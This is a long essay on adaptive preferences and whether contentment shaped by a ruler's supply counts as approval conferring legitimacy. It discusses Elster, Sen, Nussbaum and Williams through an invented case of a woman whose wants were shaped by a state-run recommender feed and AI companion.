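# Adaptive preferences and AI: when does contentment count as approval of those in power?

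## What are adaptive preferences, and why do they matter for approval of those in power?

An adaptive preference is one that a person has because of the limits on what is available to them. The usual example is Aesop's fox, who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers and economists have debated such preferences since at least the early 1980s, mainly because they are a problem for any theory that measures how well people are doing by how far they get what they want. A person who has learned to want little is easy to satisfy. The same problem arises in politics, where rulers often cite people's satisfaction as a sign of their right to rule, although people may be satisfied because they have adapted to what their rulers offer.

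Ruth, an invented example, wanted to be a structural engineer when she was twenty-five. She saw four or five close friends most weeks, and she went to town council meetings because she meant to stand for election one day. At forty, she has no job and is not looking for one. A government-controlled company pays her a monthly income. The same company runs the feed that fills her evenings, which is a recommender system (software that chooses and orders what users see, usually by predicting their behaviour). It also supplies her AI companion, a chatbot that she treats as a friend and confides in. When a pollster rings, Ruth tells him that she is content with her life and approves of the people who run the country.

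She means what she says and is not afraid of the pollster. If she were lying out of fear, we could discount her answer without a theory of adaptive preferences.

### What Ruth's answer contains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". A person can therefore have a preference without ever acting on it. An aspiration is what a person hopes or aims to have, do or become, including things not now on offer. Ruth may still rank a job in engineering above no job if someone asks her, but she does not aspire to one.

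Contentment is being satisfied with one's life or situation, and it implies no judgment about who governs. At twenty-five, Ruth had many aspirations and little contentment. Approval is a favourable attitude to a ruler, institution or system, which a survey or rating might record. At forty, Ruth was content, but she could still have told the pollster that the government was corrupt.

Endorsement is approval that reflects the person's own judgment and so carries moral weight. It is hard to identify from outside. If Ruth tells a telephone pollster that she approves of the government, she may have compared it with the alternatives and decided in its favour. Or she may be comfortable and not have thought about the question for ten years. She would be sincere in either case, and the pollster would record the same answer.

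Someone who sees that a woman opens a feed every night might infer that she prefers it, then that she is content, that she approves, and finally that she endorses the people who run it. Any of these steps can fail. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws a related distinction for the design of AI systems between what a person instructs, what she intends, what her behaviour reveals that she prefers, what she would prefer if she were rational and informed, and what is in her interest. Behaviour is the easiest of these to collect data on, but he thinks it is a poor guide alone, partly because people who have had little may want little. A system that serves the wants it infers from such behaviour uses data already shaped by deprivation.

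### Three ways in which wants come to fit supply

Ruth used to want three things that she no longer wants, and she need not have lost them all in the same way.

In the case of the career, suppose that the engineering firms in her region closed, and that after three years of applications she stopped minding. She may now say that the work was tedious anyway. This is resignation, which means losing a want because one cannot satisfy it. Jon Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, the essay that gave adaptive preferences their name, traces resignation to the strain of wanting what one cannot have. In his account, a process the person is unaware of relieves that strain, usually by lowering their opinion of whatever is out of reach.

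Ruth's friends, by contrast, still live where they always did and would be glad to hear from her. But seeing them meant fixing a date, crossing town and sometimes sitting through a long complaint, and talking to the companion involves none of that. The calls became rarer, and after a while she stopped missing them. This is substitution, in which someone loses a want because an easier satisfaction has taken its place. It doesn't involve sour grapes, since Ruth still speaks warmly of her friends.

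Someone else may also have caused the change on purpose. Suppose the provider's staff noticed that people who followed council business complained more than others, and set the feed to show them less of it. The political theorist Steven Lukes, whom Elster quotes, called getting others to have the desires you want them to have "the supreme exercise of power". He thought that control of information, the mass media and ordinary socialisation were enough to do this.

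It is hard to say whether Ruth lost her interest in politics in this way. The council might have lost its powers and she may have resigned herself to that, or she might have found the feed more fun than a budget meeting. There are also innocent explanations. She may have sat through enough meetings to learn that she disliked them, or she may have deliberately set out to want less, as the Stoics advised. Elster calls the second of these character planning and distinguishes both from adaptation. In every case, an observer sees only that she no longer goes to council meetings. Ingrid Robeyns, in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, warns outsiders against finding adaptive preferences where there are none. One mistake she lists, following the philosopher Serene Khader, is taking a trade-off between different parts of a good life for an adaptive preference.

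The route by which a want disappears affects what could bring it back. Elster takes adaptive preferences to be reversible, so if the firms reopened, Ruth's old ambition might return. Nothing comparable would bring back her wish for her friends, because that option was never closed to her. The route also matters for blame. Planting requires someone to do it, whereas resignation and substitution can happen without anyone intending them, even when they suit the government very well. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's study of authority in the ancient world, Elster insists that although rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, the explanation lies with the subjects, who would find constant frustration unbearable.

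Elster doubted that rulers could plant wants in their subjects at all. He thought rulers do induce convenient beliefs and values, but only so long as they are not trying to. There is some evidence for his doubt in commerce. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in 1967 that the largest American firms could more or less decree what customers would like, and General Motors was a favourite example. David Henderson, in Econlib's *John Kenneth Galbraith*, points out that by 2005 the company's share of the American market had fallen to less than half of what it was when Galbraith wrote. But General Motors had competitors, unlike Ruth's provider. Elster, writing in 1982, was also not considering a system that records how each person responds and adjusts what she sees next, so his doubt about what rulers can do may be out of date.

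Most of the classic literature is about resignation. Much of it comes from the capability approach, which judges how people fare by their real opportunities to do or be something valuable. Robeyns describes the general concern there as deprived people who adjust to poor circumstances and then report more well-being than those circumstances warrant. The economist Amartya Sen has this concern when he writes of the ill-fed person who learns to take pleasure in "small mercies", and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum largely shares it. Elster excludes manipulation by others from his term altogether. He also proposes a practical check that substitution would pass. If a person wants to do something and knows they are free to do it or not, then necessity cannot have shaped the want, though he grants that some other "disreputable" mechanism may have. Ruth is free to ring her friends or talk to the companion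 instead, so her preference for the companion passes this check. The writers who built the theory had scarcity in mind, but much of Ruth's situation is abundance.

### Legitimacy as a fact and as a moral standing

How Ruth's approval affects the government's legitimacy depends on what "legitimate" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive sense from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if its subjects believe it is. They may believe this because the order has existed for a long time, because they have faith in the leader, or because they trust that the rules are lawful. Weber used the concept to explain why some regimes are more stable than others. He held that a regime whose subjects believe in it is more stable than one that rests on their self-interest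 or habits.

In this factual sense, Ruth's acceptance of the government counts, wherever it came from. A ruler who cares only about stability has no reason to ask how she came to accept it.

In the normative sense, legitimacy is the right to rule. The philosopher John Rawls asks whether the state's coercive power is justified. Joseph Raz asks whether an authority that people in fact obey also has the right it claims, which a merely effective authority may lack. A government can be legitimate as a matter of fact but lack moral standing. The reverse can also happen, if a people rejects a government that treats it well.

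Two accounts might explain how people's approval of a ruler could make that ruler legitimate. The best known is John Locke's, which holds that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it, expressly or tacitly. Even for Locke consent was not enough, since a government that sets aside natural law is illegitimate whatever its subjects have agreed to. Consent is also something a person does, whereas approval is an attitude, so what Ruth told the pollster is at best related to the consent Locke required. The political theorist David Beetham argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which takes more than their believing it is legitimate. This helps only if those beliefs are sound, and if the ruler has shaped them too, they raise the same problem as the approval.

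Raz thinks that an authority is normally justified, whether or not people approve of it, if they do better by the reasons that already apply to them when they follow its directives than when they decide for themselves. Their approval might still be evidence that the authority is justified, since people who are well served have some tendency to notice. But adaptation weakens this evidence, because someone who has come to expect very little is a poor judge of whether she is well served. So even a philosopher who thinks approval alone cannot justify an authority has a reason to ask how Ruth came to approve.

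### The puzzle

One can set the worry out in three lines.

1. Approval of a ruler supports the ruler's claim to rule.
2. Ruth's approval exists because of what the ruler supplied or withheld.
3. So Ruth's approval may not support the ruler's claim to rule.

The third line does not follow from the first two. The second gives the origin of her approval, but nothing in the first makes origins relevant. The conclusion needs another premise about which origins spoil approval, and the obvious candidates are far too strong. "Approval does not count if something outside the person caused it" would rule out all approval, since every preference has outside causes. "Approval does not count if the ruler caused it" is narrower but still fails. A man who approves of the government because it built the hospital that saved his daughter approves because of what the ruler supplied, and it is hard to think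 of a better reason. If the rule also covered disapproval, it would discount the objections of an editor who hates the government for closing his newspaper.

Economists had this argument about consumer goods a generation before Elster. In *The Dependence Effect* (1958), Galbraith argued that satisfying wants does not count in an economy's favor if the economy created those wants. He imagined a man whom demons fill every morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots or orange squash. There is every reason to find him the goods, but if he has been cultivating the demons himself, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Friedrich Hayek replied that hardly any wants are innate beyond food, shelter and sex. People learn the rest from those around them, including the love of music and literature, so he thought that dismissing wants because they are learned would mean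 dismissing culture.

Hayek's reply is decisive against the broad premise. It does less damage to a narrow one, and Galbraith seems to have meant the narrow one, since he was willing to see wants satisfied even if their origins were, as Henderson quotes him, "bizarre, frivolous, or even immoral". What he objected to was a circle: the supplier creates the want and then takes credit for meeting it. (Some philosophers would drop the subject at this point. Dale Dorsey's paper on adaptive preferences bears the title *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018).)

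Bernard Williams gave a political version of the circle, which he called the critical theory principle. As Aytac (2022) explains it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of the case for a coercive power carries no weight if they accept it only because that same power has brought them to do so. Williams's fear, quoted in Hall's *The Basic Legitimation Demand* (2015), is that "people can be drilled by coercive power into accepting its exercise". The principle is a serious candidate for the missing premise. It does not discount the gratitude of the man with the hospital, who has a reason for it that nobody drilled into him. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams asks whether somebody's power is the *sole* reason why a person accepts a claim, and for this man it plainly is not.

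The principle plausibly applies if the provider thinned out the political news so that Ruth would stop caring about the council, because Williams counted indoctrination through state media as a use of coercive power. If the government closed the engineering firms and she made her peace with that, the principle might apply, depending on whether closing off a career counts as coercion. It hardly applies in the case of her friends, because nobody threatened Ruth or kept anything from her, and the companion was a gift. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams as then asking whether people would still accept their rulers if they were not subject to force. For Ruth the answer may well be yes, since force was never what kept her happy.

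Aytac makes the opposite objection, that the principle excludes too much. Some people accept a state because its power over other groups is part of how they see themselves. The state's power produces their acceptance, so the principle discounts it, even though the state is not coercing them. He would revise the principle to discount acceptance only when it rests on domination of the people who give it. The revised principle would count the proud majority's approval and, on the face of it, Ruth's preference for her companion as well.

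## What did Elster say goes wrong in the fable of the fox and the grapes?

Williams asked what a power had done to get people to accept it. Elster wrote about a fable with no ruler, in which a fox can't reach some grapes. He discussed it in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, a collection that Sen and Williams (1982) edited, and then in a chapter of his 1983 book, which Cambridge University Press reissued as *Sour Grapes* (2016). He was criticizing utilitarianism, which in the form he discusses holds that a society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants.

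### Why a utilitarian sees no loss

Elster thinks the fox came to find the grapes sour only because he was already convinced that he would get none. Suppose that someone shares out the grapes by asking who wants them. The fox doesn't, so leaving him out deprives him of nothing he wants. But his exclusion explains that preference, so it is hard to see how the preference could justify leaving him out.

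In their introduction to the collection, Sen and Williams trace this kind of mistake to how little a utilitarian needs to know about anyone. Once he knows a person's level of utility, he has no further direct interest in her, so he leaves out facts such as how she came to want what she wants. They compare people in such a theory to petrol tanks in an analysis of national petrol consumption. They add that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, though freedom might still be valuable to her.

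Richard Holton, in his preface to the 2016 reissue of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, considers the extreme case. If people could adapt to anything, any action would satisfy them, and a theory on which we should satisfy people would give us no reason to choose one action over another.

La Fontaine's version of the fable, which Elster prints at the head of the chapter, ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Below it, Elster quotes a reply from the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who thought the attitude would be good Buddhism if the fox hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes. Elster's critics have since argued over both ideas.

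### How the want disappears

The process starts with the strain of wanting something one can't have. To explain how people escape this strain, Elster draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger, who proposed that people reduce "cognitive dissonance", the discomfort of having attitudes that clash. Because the fox can't reach the grapes, he comes to think they are sour. He then no longer wants them, and the strain goes away.

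Something like a drive changes the fox's wants without his noticing, so Elster expects the change to go too far. A person who deliberately trimmed her wants could stop once they fitted her situation, but a drive may carry her well past that point. Elster suggests that in societies where few people rise, everyone mistakes a low chance of rising for no chance, and adjusts their wants to match. On this account, Ruth might lose interest in an evening class in structural engineering that she could in fact attend.

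Elster may be wrong that the desire goes away. Hugh Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, offers another reading of Elster's examples, in which the person still wants the thing but works up a dislike of it and gets into the habit of dwelling on its defects. This would explain why the dislike is stronger than it needs to be, and why it vanishes so quickly when the thing comes within reach. It also makes contentment look more fragile, since subjects who have covered up their desires in this way could stop approving of their ruler as soon as a rival offered them what they wanted.

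### Other explanations for the same words

Elster imagines someone who fails to get a promotion he badly wanted. If he decides that the top job isn't worth having anyway, his preference has adapted. If he decides that his superiors are afraid of his ability, he has kept the preference and changed a belief about the situation, which Elster calls rationalisation. Or he may see that he is frustrated, understand why, and rearrange his life to enjoy the leisure that a less prestigious job allows. This third response, character planning, starts from a desire about his own desires. It usually works by raising his opinion of what he has, whereas the fox comes to think less of the grapes he can't reach.

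The same example can illustrate the remaining contrasts. He might have done the top job for six months as a stand-in and learned that he disliked it. He might have asked years ago never to be considered because he wanted his evenings free, which would be precommitment, the deliberate restriction of one's own options. Or his manager might have talked him out of his ambition to keep him where he was, which would be manipulation.

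Elster separates learning from adaptation mainly by asking whether the change in preference would reverse. In his example, a farm worker is reluctant to move to the city but prefers it once he is there. If he has learned what city life is like, moving back to the farm would not by itself undo the change. If he has only got used to the city, moving back would restore his old preference. He would then prefer whichever place he was in, so a planner who wanted to respect his preferences could not use them to decide where he should live. Elster recognizes that the test is imperfect, because addiction can be irreversible too.

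In precommitment, the desire comes before the restriction. Elster says some people marry so that they can't leave each other on a whim. They limit their options because of what they want, whereas the fox wants less because his options are limited. A ruler might claim that his subjects are like the married couple and have few choices because they never wanted many. Elster replies, following Veyne, that people who glorify their rulers often start doing so after they have submitted. Even a real precommitment can go bad, since a couple may end up staying together only because they can't leave.

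The fable is hard to place among these distinctions. In the French version the fox says that the grapes are too green, which is a claim about the grapes rather than about his preferences, and Elster grants that a changed belief and a changed preference can be hard to tell apart. Breakey, following Donald Bruckner, thinks that the fox's only irrationality is his false belief. If so, tasting a grape would cure him, though it would not change a fox who knew that the grapes were sweet and had stopped caring for sweet things.

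### The freedom to do otherwise

Elster admits that he cannot define an autonomous want, one that is properly the person's own, and can only list ways in which wants fail to be autonomous. But he thinks he can rule out adaptation when the person knows she is free to do otherwise.

Elster reached this condition through an argument about freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin had objected to defining freedom as being able to do what one wants, because one could then make people freer by conditioning them to want less. A prisoner who no longer cared to go outside would be a free man. Berlin therefore gave less weight to what people actually want and more to what they could do if they came to want it. Elster keeps wants in the definition but asks where they came from. On his view, other things being equal, a person's freedom depends on the number and importance of the things she wants to do,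 is free to do and is free not to do.

Someone with many wants she can't satisfy evidently doesn't make a habit of limiting her wants to what she can get, so one can put more trust in the wants she does satisfy. A subject's approval of the government is therefore better evidence if she also complains about bus fares and the closing of the library than if she wants nothing she hasn't got. Elster adds that even where people have many options, one may suspect adaptation if the best thing they can imagine is also something they can have. Ruth's preference for the companion passes his main condition, but if she wishes for nothing beyond what the provider supplies, he would still have grounds for suspicion. He allows, though, that she might have reached that state by deliberate character planning.

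For cases like that, he tentatively proposes a further check. When a person's options change, a preference may become indifference, or indifference may become a preference, but the person should not reverse the ranking of any two options. In symbols, if P₁ stands for the person's strict preferences under the old set of options and P₂ for those under the new set, there should be no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to reverse his ranking of raspberries and strawberries. Elster also gives the example of a man who, while free, would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, comes to rank being a guard above being free.

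### How the welfare ranking flips

Some invented numbers show what such a swap does to a utilitarian's advice. Suppose that these are Ruth's utilities for two ways of living.

| | Engineering job | Life on the monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the firms closed | 10 | 4 |
| At forty, after adapting | 3 | 6 |

The closure left Ruth 6 points worse off by her earlier utilities, but returning to engineering would leave her 3 points worse off by her present ones. A government that considers only what she wants now has no reason to reopen the firms, even if doing so were free, although the closure produced those wants. If Ruth had instead tried to make the best of life at home without disparaging engineering, the lower row might be 10 and 9. She would still prefer engineering, and her utility at home would be 9 instead of 6.

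A utilitarian who thinks such numbers can be compared over time can say that the closure was a loss, because Ruth went from 10 to 6. Elster accepts that this version of the theory, cardinal utilitarianism, can handle cases where preferences follow circumstances. An ordinal utilitarian, who works only with rankings, cannot handle them, because the job is higher in one ranking and lower in the other, and he has no basis for choosing between the two rankings.

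But the cardinal answer depends on Ruth's score of 6 for life at home. If the provider made life at home so pleasant that she scored it at 11, the closure of the firms would count as a benefit by the same reasoning.

In Elster's own example, people gain options instead of losing them. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing, supposing that it raised people's wants faster than their means of satisfying them. In his model, people before industrialisation prefer the world they have. Afterwards, people prefer the new world to the old one but would like a still richer one even more, so they are less satisfied than their grandparents were. For example, the grandparents might score village life at 10, while the grandchildren score the factory town at 8, a richer town at 9 and the village at 3. The ordinal utilitarian again cannot say which world was better. The cardinal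 utilitarian has to say that the village was better, by 10 to 8, although nobody in the town would go back.

Elster finds this unacceptable. He doesn't believe that the smallest loss of welfare always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. He says nobody wants to solve social problems by handing out tranquillisers on a vast scale, and he thinks it is no better for people to tranquillise themselves by adapting. He quotes Friedrich Engels, who called the old rural life "cosily romantic" but still thought it unworthy of human beings.

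This is a thought experiment with a historical setting. Elster assumes that workers were frustrated by their new wants and does not try to show it. He also acknowledges a gap in his argument. People may be frustrated because they expect too much, and a utilitarian can reasonably discount disappointment that rests on irrational expectations. The same doubt applies to a finding he cites from *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the United States military. Men were more frustrated about promotion in the services where their chances of it were better. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to inflated hopes. Elster suggests that better chances may have released the men from adaptive preferences, so that they began to want promotions they had previously dismissed. If he is right, a government that opens up careers to its people may hear more complaints, and those complaints would not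 be a sign that it is ruling worse.

### Resignation that suits the ruler

In the fable, nobody put the grapes out of the fox's reach, but Lukes was interested in cases where someone has put what a person wants out of reach. Elster finds two possible claims in what Lukes wrote.

Lukes might mean that rulers set out to make their subjects want what suits the rulers. Elster doubts that they can, because he thinks a subject's inner states are "essentially byproducts", which a ruler can bring about only while aiming at something else. He compares them to love or spontaneity, which nobody can produce in another person by command.

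Lukes might instead mean that subjects have these wants because the wants serve the rulers. Elster's objection, which he drew from Veyne, is that subjects resign themselves for their own relief. Their resignation benefits the ruler, but that benefit doesn't cause it.

Both replies work well against a ruler who tries to change people's minds directly. They are much weaker against a provider that chooses what people can have. A government can deliberately close a firm, even though it can't command love. If Elster is right about the mechanism, a government could change what people want just by narrowing their options and waiting for their wants to adjust.

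Elster condemns the deliberate manipulation of wants outright, but he separates it from adaptation on the ground that manipulation comes from outside the person and adaptation from within. He has no category for Ruth's case, in which the change happens within her but somebody outside arranged it. If the firms closed because they ran out of orders, the government was merely lucky that she accepted the loss. If the government closed them expecting her to settle for less, it is also responsible for her acceptance, although the process in her head is exactly the same.

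Elster's reply to the other claim also weakens. To say that people have certain wants *because* those wants serve the ruler, we need a process by which the benefit to the ruler sustains the wants. A provider could supply one by trying several arrangements and keeping whichever led to the fewest complaints. Its staff wouldn't need a theory of contentment or any intention to shape people's desires. People would still be content partly because their contentment suited the provider, which is the explanation Elster thought implausible.

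### Does the mechanism separate the fox from the Stoic?

The fox and the Stoic both end up wanting only what they can have. Elster thinks that in general we can tell them apart only by looking at how their desires formed, and his critics have questioned whether that works.

Luc Bovens (1992), in *Sour Grapes and Character Planning*, looks at the preferences a person ends up with. He argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and that sour grapes does not. Ben Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, summarises the idea as the fox changing his mind about a particular item without reasoning about whether that type of thing is desirable. Ruth would fit the description if she called her old career tedious but still admired engineers and hoped that her niece would become one. A practical advantage of this account is that an interviewer could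 look for such a mismatch without knowing anything about Ruth's past. The best reply comes from David Zimmerman, who objects, in Colburn's summary, that Bovens's focus on the content of preferences makes him miss important variants of adaptation. If Ruth also stopped admiring engineers and told her niece not to become one, her preferences would be coherent, but only because she had adapted more thoroughly.

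Zimmerman has a quarrel with Elster too. In *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building* (2003) he describes people who deliberately resign themselves to oppressive necessity. A woman in this position knows what she is doing and why, so by Elster's lights she seems to be planning her character, and yet Zimmerman thinks that her autonomy may suffer just as the fox's does. Elster can answer that he never took planning to guarantee autonomy. He mentions people who are addicted to willpower, and he claims only that planning can make someone better off without making her less autonomous. But he also says that he doesn't think the bad cases centrally important. Under an oppressive government they could be common, and without a definition of autonomy he has no way to pick them out. (Colburn is among those who have tried to supply what is missing.)

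Tore Sandven goes further than either. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) he denies that adjusting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy or rationality, and he blames Elster's conclusion on a defective picture of human experience. Breakey makes a similar case, drawing on the Stoics and Epicureans. He argues that wants one can't satisfy bring disappointment, anxiety and wasted effort, so it is sensible to lose them, even if one barely notices doing so. He borrows Nussbaum's example of children who wish they could fly but get over it, and are better off for doing so.

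Sandven overstates the disagreement if he means that Elster condemns all adaptation, because Elster regards Stoic self-mastery as a form of freedom. They actually disagree about the gradual, half-noticed adjustment that most people make, and on this point Breakey has the better argument. It would be strange to tell a man who has got over a lost love that he is less autonomous because he didn't plan to get over it.

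This defends the fox, but Elster's complaint was about whoever shares out the grapes. Even if the fox may be wise to stop wanting what he can't have, it doesn't follow that someone who keeps the grapes from him can give his indifference as the reason. Breakey leaves room for this, since he accepts sensible adaptive preferences as the person's own but is cautious about letting them play certain roles in politics.

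## Do deprived people come to want less, as Sen and Nussbaum claim?

Elster needed only one imaginable case in which people's wants adjust to their options, so a fable about a fox was enough. Sen and Nussbaum claim that this happens to a great many real people, especially poor women, and that economists and governments who judge well-being by satisfaction therefore misjudge how those people are doing. This is partly a factual claim, and although philosophers often repeat it, the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect.

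### Why Sen distrusts reported happiness

Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, compares what women in poor countries say with what happens to them. Europe and North America had about 106 women for every 100 men, while the less developed countries had about 97. He calculates that India would have had about 30 million more women if it had matched Africa's average ratio. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and medical care, so he suspects neglect. Yet observers had often remarked that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her personal welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer by describing how her family was doing.

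Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen disagrees, because a malnourished woman is badly off whether or not she has a view about it. He also thinks her attitude helps explain why she is malnourished. He writes that inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived". If she doesn't distinguish her own interests from her family's, she is unlikely to object when the others eat first.

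His general argument is that people who have been deprived for a long time may be used to inequality, may not know that things could change, or may have given up hope. It then makes sense for them to enjoy what they have and stop wanting what they are unlikely to get, since this spares them disappointment. But it also makes their satisfaction a poor measure of how well off they are. Suppose one woman wants ten things and gets six, while another wants three and gets all three. The second has satisfied all her desires and the first only 60 per cent of hers, although the first has twice as much.

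The second woman need not be irrational here, so Sen can accept Breakey's defence of sensible adaptation. But he conflates three things. Being unaware of an alternative is a lack of information, giving up on it is a change in what one wants or hopes for, and accepting the established order as legitimate, which he also mentions, is a kind of approval. A villager might badly want a clinic and still think the headman is entitled to refuse her one.

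### How wanting less can leave someone with less

Low expectations can also make a person's situation worse. Sen treats the household as a bargain in which the members gain by cooperating but have to divide the gains. A standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, picks the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over what each would have if cooperation broke down.

Suppose a husband and wife have 12 units of food to share, and neither gets any if they fail to agree. If each cares only about their own share, and the husband's share is x, the product of their gains is x(12 − x). It is highest when x is 6, so they split the food equally. Now suppose the wife sees her interest as three-quarters her own share and one-quarter her husband's. The product becomes x[¾(12 − x) + ¼x], which is highest when x is 9. She gets 3 units instead of 6, although nobody has threatened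 her and she needs as much food as before.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what Sen calls the perceived interest response, in which someone who values her own well-being less gets a worse deal, other things being equal. He adds that whoever does badly in one round tends to enter the next in a weaker position, for instance with less schooling or job training. So when deprivation leads people to want less, their low wants can deprive them further.

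Sen doesn't think this adaptation is permanent. He expects politics and paid work outside the home to change how women see their own interests. He points out that Indian women seemed to fare better relative to men in the southern states, where they earned more outside the home, than in Punjab and Haryana. The comparison fits his account, but these regions differ in other ways. Higher earnings would also strengthen a woman's bargaining position even if her view of her own interests stayed the same.

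### The widows near Calcutta

Sen's best-known evidence about what deprived people say is a health survey from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in an area near Calcutta. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did. *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (Lal and Seal, 1949) appears to be the survey he drew on. Sen regarded widows as one of the most deprived groups in Indian society, so he didn't believe they were that much healthier than widowers. He thought they had come to accept poor health as normal. If he was right, an official who sent doctors wherever people complained most would have missed many widows who needed care.

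The two groups answered the survey differently, but their answers alone don't show who was healthier. Men could generally remarry much more easily than women, so the men who were still widowers may have been unusually old or ill. Wives were also often younger than their husbands, so some widows would have been younger than one might assume.

The answers also don't show what the widows wanted. A widow may have thought she was well, or she may have known she was ill and thought it improper to tell an interviewer. Either way, she may still have wanted to be healthy. And a survey taken at one time can't show that anyone's standards had changed.

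The underlying problem affects all surveys in which people rate their own health. As *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* explains, people may draw the lines between "good" and "poor" in different places. Suppose a widow and a widower both have a true health of 40 on a scale from 0 to 100. If she calls her health poor only below 30, and he calls his poor below 60, then only he will report poor health.

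Researchers can get around this problem by medically examining the people they survey. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what Indians said about hypertension and lung disease with the results of diagnostic tests on the same people. The self-reports substantially understated disease. This supports Sen's advice not to rely on what people say, but it is weak evidence for his explanation, because people with high blood pressure often feel nothing and can miss it without having lowered their expectations. Earlier studies, mostly from rich countries, had also found significant gaps between self-reports and diagnoses.

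If deprivation lowers people's standards, comparisons of rich and poor people should show it, but the results are mixed. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, a study of Indian respondents, reports no statistically significant difference between wealth groups and presents this as a challenge to Sen. It also cites Subramanian and colleagues, who found that poorer Indians were more likely than richer ones to report illness and poor health.

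The finding by Subramanian and colleagues rules out a strong version of Sen's claim, in which poor people adapt so completely that their answers don't reveal their worse health. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which they adapt partly. If poor people's health is 30 points worse than rich people's and they report it as 10 points worse, they report worse health than the rich but still understate their disadvantage.

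Studies that find no difference are harder to interpret. *‘In general, how do you feel today?’*, a discussion of self-rated health among older Indians, mentions researchers who found that mothers' reports of their children's diarrhoea did not vary with social position and concluded that such reports are misleading. They may be right, since Sen would predict equal reports even if some groups' children were ill more often. But the reports would also be equal if the children were equally healthy, so we need to know their actual health before counting the result for either side.

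### Wants that never formed

Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She makes the argument at greater length in *Women and Human Development*, using the lives of women in India as examples.

Vasanti stayed for years with a husband who abused her. She seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of women's lot, something a wife who depended on her husband had to put up with. She didn't think of it as a violation of her rights. Eventually she left him and went on to help other battered women report their cases to the police.

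Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. At home, her husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She didn't protest about either, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. Nussbaum stresses that Jayamma wasn't meek, since she defended her bodily integrity fiercely. But she seemed to have no sense that her employer or her husband was wronging her.

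Nussbaum's third example is a group of severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before the government ran a consciousness-raising programme there, they had apparently felt no anger about these conditions and didn't consider themselves malnourished. By the time Nussbaum talked with them, they were protesting to the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They answered "We are cleaner now" when she asked what had changed most.

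None of these women is much like Elster's fox, which wanted the grapes first and then stopped. Nothing suggests that Jayamma had ever expected equal pay and then talked herself out of it. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* (2009), a paper about young people who had rejected higher education, describes this as a contrast between Elster's sour grapes and the self-abnegation that concerns Sen and Nussbaum. Nussbaum's notion of adaptation includes habits people have had since childhood, even if those habits replaced no earlier want.

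When the engineering firms closed, Ruth lost an ambition, and a utilitarian who compared her utility before and after the closure could at least detect a fall. Suppose her niece grew up after the closure and never thought of becoming an engineer. The niece has given up nothing, so there is no earlier level of satisfaction to compare with her present one. Her preferences are still adaptive if the limits on her options explain them. A government that wanted a contented population would find the niece's generation easier to satisfy than Ruth's.

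### Why measure capabilities?

If someone has never wanted more, we can't tell from her past wants that she has too little. We need a standard that doesn't depend on what she wants, and Sen and Nussbaum both use capabilities. For Sen, these are what a person is able to do or be, such as being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness, reading and writing, taking part in community life and appearing in public without shame. By this standard, the women in Andhra Pradesh were badly off before the programme, whatever they would have said in a survey.

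Nussbaum reaches a similar view by rejecting two extremes. Subjective welfarism counts all existing preferences equally, which implies that the kiln's wages are acceptable as long as Jayamma accepts them. Platonism, as Nussbaum calls it, gives people's desires no role in showing what is good, so it wouldn't count as evidence for the changes in Andhra Pradesh that the women liked them and wouldn't have gone back. Nussbaum starts from an independent account of what people need to live well and gives desire a limited supporting role.

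Critics accuse feminists who argue like this of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas about what was right. Nussbaum replies that tradition and intimidation can manipulate even people's preference for basic liberties, so refusing to criticise existing desires isn't necessarily more democratic. She also answers the charge of coercion well by making capability the political goal, so that women decide for themselves whether to use their opportunities. The women's satisfaction afterwards may not answer the charge of brainwashing, because successful brainwashing would leave them satisfied too. The programme's claims about dirty water give her a better answer, because they were true and the women could check some of them for themselves.

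Measuring capabilities doesn't entirely remove the problem of adaptation. In the LibreTexts chapter, Robeyns gives two ways it can return. If people choose democratically which capabilities to measure, a group with low aspirations may leave out the ones it thinks it will never have. A person may also have an opportunity but believe that it isn't open to her, or that she shouldn't take it. An observer who respects her choice will then record her as free but uninterested.

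A measure of capabilities would capture only part of what Ruth has lost. It would count the closing of the engineering firms, because she can no longer do that work, but not the loss of her friends, because she could ring them tonight.

### Do people's aspirations actually fall?

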